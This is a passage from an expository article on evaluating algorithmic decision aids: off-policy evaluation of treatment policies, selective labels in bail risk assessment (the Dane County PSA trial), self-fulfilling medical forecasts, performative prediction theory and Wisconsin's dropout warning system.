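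| The same, with the penalty relative to the expected penalty | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |

With the penalty included, the learned policy seemed clearly better than the doctors. To test this result, Rhee predicted each patient's three-month outcome from information recorded before treatment, which accounted for 70% of the variation. Rhee then rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After a similar adjustment to the penalty, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Among 35,744 patients with one-year results, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

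Rhee attributes the fall to the original reward, which mainly recorded how ill patients had been on arrival and which the evaluation wrongly counted as a benefit of treatment, but this explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a prediction based only on pre-treatment information should shift the value of every policy by the same amount, because every policy starts with the same patients. With perfect estimation, this step alone would not change the gap between a given policy and the doctors. The adjusted reward also left out two parts of the standard one, an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for a Rankin score of 0 or 1, and their omission may explain some of the fall. It cannot explain the similar fall in the one-year results, where neither reward had these parts, so errors in estimation or a change in the policy itself probably contributed. Rhee seems to have trained a new policy for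 each reward, so the last two rows of the table may describe different policies from the first two.

Either way, the results are too unstable to support a claim of improvement. When Rhee adjusted the three-month outcome but left the penalty alone, the estimate was −0.0065, so changing the reward could move the estimate by nearly 0.017, more than any gain in the table. The *p*-values are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from 15 runs of the analysis that reused the same patients and mainly measure how consistent those runs were. Even a true gain of 0.0101 would be only 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale.

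Importance sampling was not a workable alternative because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the records, equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients. Rhee attributes this to uneven prescribing. Doctors gave 59% of patients two antiplatelet drugs and only 2.5% an anticoagulant alone. Overlap can therefore be poor even when, as here, there are only two decisions per patient.

The study is a preprint by a single author, Rhee, who works at JLK, a company in Seoul. Rhee acknowledges that the hospitals already follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for improvement, and that the adjustment may have removed some real benefit. Because 98.3% of the patient information was the same at both decisions, the data were not a good test of sequential treatment. The study is evidence that a significant result can disappear after a reasonable change in the analysis, but it is weaker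 evidence that no better policy exists.

### Hidden confounders over many decisions

None of these estimators can correct for a confounder that the records leave out. A doctor may give more vasopressor because a patient looks grey and confused, and the database may contain neither fact. Decisions to stop active treatment can also bias the results. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose doctors had apparently stopped trying to keep them alive, since those decisions were not aimed at survival. But they identified these patients partly by their deaths, removing people who stopped vasopressors and died within a day while keeping similar people who stopped and survived. This could make stopping the drug look safer than it was.

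The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result completely. For an observed risk ratio *RR* above 1, it equals *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would mean that only an extremely strong confounder could account for it. Rhee concludes that the E-value missed the problem because it tests for hidden confounders and not for flaws in the reward.

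A simpler explanation is that the E-value was far too high. To get a risk ratio, Rhee divided the gain by a standard error, a conversion the preprint describes as non-standard. The result therefore depends on how consistent the estimates were across runs and can be large even when the effect is tiny. The usual conversion divides by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If that standard deviation is about two points on the Rankin scale, the E-value is about 1.2, and a very weak confounder could explain the whole gain.

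With repeated decisions, small errors from hidden confounding multiply. Suppose 100 equally weighted records match a policy, and 80 of these patients survived. Suppose also that a hidden confounder could make the weight for each decision wrong by a factor of up to 1.1 in either direction. The lowest possible survival rate comes from reducing every survivor's weight and increasing the weight of everyone who died, and the highest comes from doing the opposite.

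| Number of decisions | Largest error in a patient's weight | Possible survival rate under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 77% to 83% |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 61% to 91% |
| 20 | 6.7 times | 8% to 99% |

After 20 decisions, the bounds are almost useless, but they cover the worst case, in which the hidden factor distorts every decision about a patient in the same direction. If it affected only one decision, such as whether to start a drug, the bounds would stay at 77% to 83% however long the treatment lasted. Analysts who have medical reasons to assume this can therefore learn much more from the same records.

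### When records are good enough

Off-policy evaluation is much more reliable when the system that made the original decisions chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities. Suppose hospital software considers two doses acceptable, chooses the lower one with probability 0.7 and the higher one with probability 0.3, and logs both numbers. If staff always give the chosen dose, no hidden confounder can affect who receives which. To estimate what would happen if everyone received the higher dose, an analyst weights each patient who received it by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. With 10,000 patients and one decision each, about 3,000 records count, all equally weighted. The hospital also has to observe the outcome whichever dose a patient received, which is impossible when the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

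Randomisation removes confounding, but few patients' records will match a long sequence of recommended treatments. If the software chose between the two doses with equal probability ten times in a row, only about 1 patient in 1,000 would receive the higher dose every time. The method therefore works best when there are few decisions or when the policy differs only slightly from current practice. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, likewise conclude that past records are better suited to refining existing treatment than to discovering new approaches. Their earlier paper also suggested evaluating policies that allow several actions in each state, so that more records match the policy and clinicians make the final choice.

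### Advice that doctors change instead of following

Policy value is calculated as if doctors always carried out the recommendations. In practice, doctors may ignore them or do something they would not otherwise have considered. Even a perfect estimate of policy value would therefore not measure what a hospital needs to know when it considers buying an adviser.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied both questions with an AI system that finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Using weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that the system's policy had a significantly higher value than the doctors' decisions. In complex cases, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems, the advantage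 disappeared and may have reversed.

The researchers then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to choose treatments for complex cases based on real patients. Five experts had already rated every available choice without seeing the AI's output. Each physician handled at least four of the six cases, one of them without AI. For the other cases, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommendation, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid.

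| | Share of decisions that experts rated best |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Physicians with a single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Estimate if they had always followed the recommendation | 31.8% |

The AI's recommendations were worse than the physicians' decisions in these cases. But physicians who saw a recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. They may also have done better than physicians without AI, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.077).

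The 56.3% is hard to explain if physicians simply followed some recommendations and ignored the rest. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions. If those decisions were as good as the AI's recommendations on average, and the rest were as good as decisions made without AI, about 43% of all decisions would have been the best available. Physicians could have exceeded 43% by following only the good recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign that they chose the AI's exact treatment more often when it was good.

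Instead, many physicians seem to have adjusted poor advice. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor, compared with 25.5% of physicians without AI. The increase was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed clearly from the result for good recommendations, where such choices became less common. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

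Physicians who were shown treatments to avoid made the best choice in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who were shown a single recommendation. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians became less likely to choose those treatments.

These findings need confirmation with real patients. The measure was expert opinion, and the analysis of adjusted advice was secondary. The study used only six cases, and in several of them the best treatments may have been close to the AI's poor recommendations. In other cases, a treatment that differed only slightly from bad advice could still be bad.

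Advice can also change the decisions of physicians who reject it, which complicates the division between people who follow advice and people who don't. When this happens, the exclusion condition fails, as it probably did in the chatbot trial. A hospital could avoid this problem by randomising and logging the recommendation physicians see, and treating that recommendation, rather than the dose, as the action being evaluated. Patients' outcomes would then reflect everything physicians did with the advice, including any changes they made to it.

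## Risk recommendations to bail judges: outcomes seen only for people released

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person until trial. Some courts give the judge a computed estimate of the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. If the judge detains the person, nobody finds out whether they would have done either if released. Hospital records, by contrast, show whether a patient survived, whatever dose the doctor chose. Researchers call this problem of missing outcomes the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

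Six invented defendants illustrate the problem. For D, E and F, no court could know what is in the last column.

| Defendant | Judge | Recommendation | Court record | What would follow release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Release | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| B | Release | Release | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| C | Release | Detain | New arrest | New arrest |
| D | Detain | Release | Unknown | New arrest |
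| E | Detain | Release | Unknown | New arrest |
| F | Detain | Detain | Unknown | No new arrest |

Among the three defendants with known outcomes, the recommendation was right about all three and the judge about two. Over all six, however, the judge was right about four and the recommendation about three. If D and E would have stayed out of trouble, the records would look the same, but the recommendation would have been right about five and the judge about two. The ranking therefore depends on D and E, whom the judge detained against the recommendation. F doesn't affect the ranking, because the judge and the recommendation agreed.

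An algorithm trained on such records has the same gap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the algorithm learns how often an outcome occurs among people a human has already selected, rather than among everyone. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem arises well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

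### Lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), dealt with the problem by using differences between judges. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the approach relies on cases reaching judges almost at random and on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each handle 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 reoffend. An analyst removes the 200 people with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 900. If 80 of those 200 reoffended, the remaining 700 include 100 who did. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with 26 fewer reoffenders, and the analyst knows the outcome of every case in the calculation.

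For the comparison to be fair, the two judges must receive similar cases. They must also influence defendants' behaviour only through the decision to release, which would be false if the strict judge supervised released defendants more closely. And the lenient judge must not be better at spotting dangerous people. If she is, some of the algorithm's apparent advantage comes from which 100 people she chose to detain before the algorithm removed anyone.

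Those 100 people are also the main weakness of the approach. It tests the algorithm as an addition to a lenient judge's decisions, but an algorithm working alone might release some of the people she detained. She may have detained them because of information the algorithm didn't have, such as a threat described in the police report. Judges may also have aims that the predicted outcome leaves out, such as preventing violence in particular, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may reflect a different priority.

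One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that people whom many judges consistently detain would have reoffended. But this relies on the judges' opinions, so it cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead treat whatever the judges knew and the algorithm did not as a hidden confounder, and calculate bounds as in the sepsis example.

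### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided some of these assumptions. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history. The PSA scores the risks of missing court and of new crime from 1 to 6, and has a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore. The recommendation is either a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first.

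In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered cases as they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only when the case number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. The most detailed analyses use 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The first of these analyses followed each person for 12 months.

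Some people given cash bail pay it and go free, so cash bail does not always mean detention. The researchers could therefore see whether people given cash bail missed court or were arrested again, and they counted a new arrest as new crime. They could not see what those people would have done with a signature bond, which is the missing label here.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups.

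| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% of cases when shown it. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the recommendation changed which defendants received cash bail more than it changed the number who did.

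The full trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people with a new-crime score of 5, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the recommendation was available. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested again, and the groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

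The county ended randomization before it had these results. In a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

### Measuring a change in errors that nobody can count

Similar arrest rates do not show whether the judge made better decisions, because a judge could prevent crime by imposing cash bail on everyone. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore count two kinds of error. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone who then reoffends, and needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond.

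Mistaken releases are visible. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, they made up 22.4% of cases without the recommendation and 21.3% with it. Nobody can count needless bail directly, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate the change. The share of people who would behave well with a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them either gets a signature bond, which is a correct release, or gets needless bail. Therefore

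change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases)

(The 2025 article prints this equation once with the sign reversed, but its main theorem is right.) Correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1% of cases, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Including the fall in mistaken releases, total errors fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement using updated records. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the margin of error could still include a useful gain. The update also lowered the share of people who missed court from 29% to 18%, which is more than the slight change it was described as.

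The calculation relies on the exclusion condition from the chatbot trial, which here means that the printout affects defendants only through the bail decision. This is plausible, since defendants probably did not know whether the judge had a printout. But contamination is possible, as in Nairobi, because the same judge decided cases with and without printouts. Restricting the analysis to first arrests, as the researchers did, does not prevent contamination.

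### Whom bail can influence

Imai and colleagues also asked whether the recommendation led to bail for the right people. They divided defendants into groups, called principal strata, by how each person would behave under each decision.

| Stratum | With a signature bond | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

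Imai and colleagues assume that cash bail never causes someone to reoffend who otherwise would not. They acknowledge that this could be wrong if paying bail leaves someone short of money. A helpful recommendation should make judges more likely to require cash bail in preventable cases, where it would stop a new offense, and less likely to require it in safe cases, where the person wouldn't reoffend either way.

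Researchers can place only some people in a stratum. Someone who gets a signature bond and doesn't reoffend is safe, and someone who reoffends despite cash bail is risky. But someone who reoffends with a signature bond may be preventable or risky, and someone who doesn't reoffend with cash bail may be safe or preventable.

This uncertainty is why the trial gives only bounds for the effect on each stratum. The recommendation can change reoffending only by changing decisions in preventable cases, so

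effect on bail in preventable cases = fall in reoffending ÷ share of preventable cases

Reoffending was 28.0% without the recommendation and 27.3% with it, a fall of about 0.7 points. At least 53% of people were safe and at least 6% were risky, so at most 41% were preventable cases. At least 0.7% must have been preventable for the fall to occur. Before allowing for chance, the recommendation therefore raised the use of bail in preventable cases by between 1.6 and 100 percentage points. The fall could easily be due to chance, so the effect may not have been positive.

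Imai and colleagues obtained narrower estimates by assuming no hidden confounders. That assumption is doubtful, because the judge also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The estimates suggested more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men who seemed risky, but the researchers presented them as preliminary and tested how much hidden information could change them.

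In their final analysis, Danser and colleagues estimated that bail could change the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If the recommendation raised the use of bail among that 5% by 13 percentage points, as it did among people with a new-crime score of 5, reoffending would fall by 0.65 points. Detecting a fall that small would take about 75,000 cases in each group, by the formula used for the Nairobi trial. The bail trial's outcomes were therefore very unlikely to show whether the advice was good.

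Danser and colleagues also suspect that the PSA predicts poorly in Dane County, because people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. But that comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If people with high scores got out mainly when the judge had other reasons to trust them, selective labels would make the scores look less informative than they were.

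### What each mistake costs

The trial had no group in which the recommendation alone decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the recommendation with the judge by using the cases where the two disagreed. When the judge did not see the recommendation, it was harsher than the judge's decision for 195 people and more lenient for 89. The records show how the 195 behaved with signature bonds, but not how the 89 would have behaved with them.

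Suppose 60 of the 195 reoffended. The judge then made 60 mistaken releases that the recommendation would have avoided, while the recommendation would have imposed needless bail on the other 135. The table gives each mistaken release a weight of 1 and shows the total weight of errors in these cases under two extreme assumptions about the 89.

| Cost of one needless bail | If none of the 89 would have reoffended | If all 89 would have reoffended |
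|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Judge 104.5, recommendation 67.5 | Judge 60, recommendation 156.5 |
| 1 | Judge 149, recommendation 135 | Judge 60, recommendation 224 |
| 2 | Judge 238, recommendation 270 | Judge 60, recommendation 359 |

If a needless bail counts twice as much as a mistaken release, the judge does better under either assumption. If it counts half as much or the same, which of the two does better depends on the 89. The judge is certain to do better once a needless bail counts more than 60 ÷ (135 − 89), or about 1.3, times as much as a mistaken release. No weighting makes the recommendation certain to do better.

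The real results follow this pattern. For new crime, the evidence clearly favoured the judge alone only if a needless bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive, and the recommendation alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The abstract's claim that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is therefore too strong for anyone who considers a new crime at least as bad as a needless bail. The evidence is firmer that the recommendation alone would have imposed more needless bail.

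An earlier, longer version of the article (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The threshold for violent crime is probably so low because only about 5% of people had a new arrest for it, so the judge's leniency led to few mistaken releases of that kind. But someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a needless bail would use a ratio of 0.1, for which the comparison is inconclusive.

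Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to decide the same cases using the same information as the PSA. It too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge, though this is weak evidence about newer models or models with access to the police account. The best way they found to combine the judge and the PSA was to show the judge the recommendation only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

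A court could learn how people like the 89 behave with signature bonds by following the recommendation in a random sample of the cases where it is more lenient than the judge. Fewer people would then face cash bail, but the court would risk some additional crime.

Even complete information about the 89 would not show whether bail did any good, because the scoring counts bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend with a signature bond. Suppose 25 of 100 people would reoffend with a signature bond, and bail would stop only 5 of them. Imposing bail on all 25 earns a perfect score, while imposing it on only those 5 counts as 20 mistaken releases, even though both policies prevent the same five people from reoffending. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on how a person would behave under both options, but scoring decisions that way generally requires stronger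 assumptions than their method makes.

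## Predictions of death and school dropout: forecasts that change what they forecast

In the bail cases, nobody saw how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Hospitals and schools usually see the outcome, but the forecast may have affected it. Doctors may withhold treatment from a patient whom a model expects to die. If the patient then dies, the prediction looks right, even though it may have contributed to the death. Teachers may give extra help to a pupil whom a model marks as likely to drop out, and that prediction will look wrong if the pupil graduates, even though it may have helped the pupil stay in school. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when its publication or use changes the outcome it predicts.

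### A forecast that withholds treatment

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will live another six months, and it reserves radiotherapy for those with the best outlook. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

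Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's apparent accuracy.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 survive | 60 of 100 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model separates people who have an outcome from people who don't. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The new policy leads to 20 more deaths, yet it raises the AUC because the two groups now differ more.

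The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting with two groups of patients. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, but with the model they treat only one group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if it makes a group's outcomes worse. They prove that if the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the model is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was at first. If doctors used to treat everyone, it is also harmful.

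Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. Someone who knows the old policy can therefore work out whether the model did harm.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
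| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUC means harm in two rows and benefit in the other two, so it is not evidence of either without the rest of the row. Real hospitals rarely fit any row exactly, because doctors already treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals adopted without a proper test. For new models, they want trials that randomly assign some caregivers to receive the predictions, as the Nairobi trial did with its diagnostic assistant.

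The harm can also become permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients then stop receiving ECMO, and more of them may die. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't see this in its records, because none of them get the treatment. The same lack of overlap made the sepsis records hard to use.

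*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast of death, a patient who would have died anyway may die from the withdrawal instead. The record looks the same as that of a patient who died from the withdrawal but would otherwise have lived, so it doesn't show whether the forecast changed the outcome.

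*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and perhaps learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for continuing to treat those patients, which would reintroduce confounding.

### Warnings that look wrong because they work

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts forecasts of death with a case that has the opposite dynamic, in which a hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and follows up with those at high risk. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and another 100 have a risk of 10%, and both predictions are correct for patients who get no follow-up. Nurses telephone everyone in the high-risk group, and only 15 of those patients are readmitted.

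The calls have prevented 25 readmissions, but they also make the model look poor. Its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and 85 of its 100 warnings look like false alarms. A manager who judged the model by these figures might well switch it off, and readmissions would return to their old level. The forecast was meant to be self-defeating, because its purpose was to help prevent the readmissions it predicted.

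Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of people with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. Both invented models fail this check after doctors or nurses start using them. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 20% survived. The hospital model predicted 40% readmission, but 15% were readmitted. If nothing else changed, these gaps measure the harm from using the cancer model and the benefit from using the hospital model.

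A second theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues follows from the same reasoning. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its predictions equal each group's outcomes under both the old and the new treatment policy. Each group's outcomes must therefore be unchanged, so either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment made no difference to its outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

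That conclusion is a little too strong. The cancer centre wanted to spare patients side effects, and it could have done so while the model stayed calibrated for survival, by withdrawing radiotherapy only from people whose survival did not depend on it. The theorem also depends on each group having its own prediction. If many kinds of patient share a prediction of 40%, a new policy could help some and harm others while the average stays at 40%.

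One problem with a forecast like "a 40% risk of readmission" is that it leaves out what the hospital will do. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, argue that when predictions guide who gets help, the right target is usually a counterfactual outcome. For example, a forecast could give a patient's risk as 40% without a telephone call and 15% with one. This forecast does not become wrong when a nurse calls, and it shows who would benefit from a call. But it requires an estimate of the effect of calling, which has to come from a randomised trial or from records with no hidden confounder.

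### Retraining on outcomes the model helped to cause

When a model drifts out of calibration, people usually retrain it on recent data. In the readmission example, the retrained model predicts a 15% risk for the high-risk patients, because only 15% of them came back while nurses were calling them. If nurses call only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they stop calling this group, and 40% come back. The next version predicts 40%, so the calls resume and the rate falls to 15% again. The prediction alternates between 15% and 40% and is wrong every time the hospital uses it.

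Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of when this happens. Let θ stand for a model's settings. A distribution map *D* gives the data that will appear after someone deploys the model, so *D*(θ) is the population as the model θ has changed it. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's error on a case *Z*, its performative risk is its average error on the data it produces:

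PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution is fixed. Here, changing θ changes both the predictions and the outcomes used to test them, so a model can be good in two different senses. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that this one produces, so retraining would not change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest performative risk when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce.

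Suppose a hospital gives every patient in some group the same predicted risk of death, θ, and the actual death rate is 0.4 + εθ. Here ε is positive if doctors give up on patients with poor forecasts and negative if the forecasts prompt extra care. A stable prediction must equal the rate it produces, so θ = 0.4 + εθ, which gives θ = 0.4 ÷ (1 − ε).

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate with no forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 |
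| Predictions from repeated retraining | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 … | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 … |
| Stable prediction, and the death rate it produces | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Prediction with the smallest performative risk | 1 | 0.325 |
| Death rate which that prediction produces | 0.9 | 0.24 |

(With ε = −0.5, the rule makes sense only for predictions up to 0.8, since a death rate can't be negative.)

Both stable predictions are perfectly calibrated. Of the patients given a forecast of 0.8, 80% die, and of those given 0.27, 27% die. But without a published forecast, the death rate in both hospitals would have been 40%, so publishing it doubled the rate in one and cut it by a third in the other. An auditor who compared forecasts with deaths would rate both hospitals as perfect and couldn't detect this difference without knowing the counterfactual rate.

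Retraining reaches the stable prediction in this example because each round halves the remaining distance. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is now the size of the effect, whichever its direction. It limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The other two numbers describe the error measure: γ is how sharply its curve bends around its lowest point, and β is how quickly its slope changes as the model or the data change. For squared error in this example both equal 2, so the effect only has to be smaller than 1. In the readmission example, a tiny change in the prediction across the 20% line moves the readmission rate by 25 points. No finite ε covers such a jump, and retraining never settles.

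An optimal prediction can harm the people it is about. When ε = 0.5, the prediction with the smallest performative risk is certain death. It is wrong for the 10% of patients who survive, but it makes outcomes so alike that its squared error is only 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe this as steering. A forecaster can reduce error by learning how people behave or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

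If the forecaster instead aimed to minimise deaths, the best prediction for ε = −0.5 would be 0.8, which by the formula would save everyone and be completely wrong. Doctors would presumably soon stop believing it. The basic theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same response.

Stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε ÷ γ, where *L* limits how fast the error changes with the data. When predictions have more influence, the two models can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Anyone can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Showing that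 it is optimal would require knowing what every other model would have done to the population.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would act on them and change the economy. The sociologist Robert Merton made the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous in 1948, using the example of a solvent bank that collapses because its depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money.

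In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Simon considered voters who rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Let *R*(*p*) be the candidate's share of the vote if pollsters publish a forecast of *p*. If they publish 0, the actual share can't be below the forecast, and if they publish 1, it can't be above. So if *R* has no jumps, the share must equal the forecast for some *p* between 0 and 1, and pollsters who publish that *p* will be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this step with a pencil line.

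The argument gives no way to find the number, and it fails for the hospital with a 20% cut-off, where *R* jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes both limits by letting forecasts be partly random. The hospital could give a randomly chosen 80% of high-risk patients a forecast just above 20%, so that nurses call them, and the rest a forecast just below. The readmission rate would then be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%, or 20%, which matches the forecasts. A test would detect a problem only if it treated 19.99% and 20.01% as quite different predictions.

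Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that are accurate in this sense, and can do so efficiently. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. But the method learns from results as they arrive, so it would be very slow for an outcome such as graduation, which takes four years.

The readmission example also shows why accuracy is a poor goal. Calling everyone would reduce readmissions to 15%, but the accurate forecasts leave a fifth of the patients without a call. Such accuracy does not even guarantee an informative forecast. Suppose that people always succeed with exactly the probability a forecaster publishes for them. A forecaster who publishes 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not distinguish one person from another. Publishing 0% or 100% would have been right every time. Perdomo proves that a forecast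 can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the largest possible performative risk.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools use dropout predictions in the hope of preventing the dropouts they predict. Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, such as test scores, attendance and family income, to predict the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils' names labelled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

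*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils with an eighth-grade score and a known result. The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

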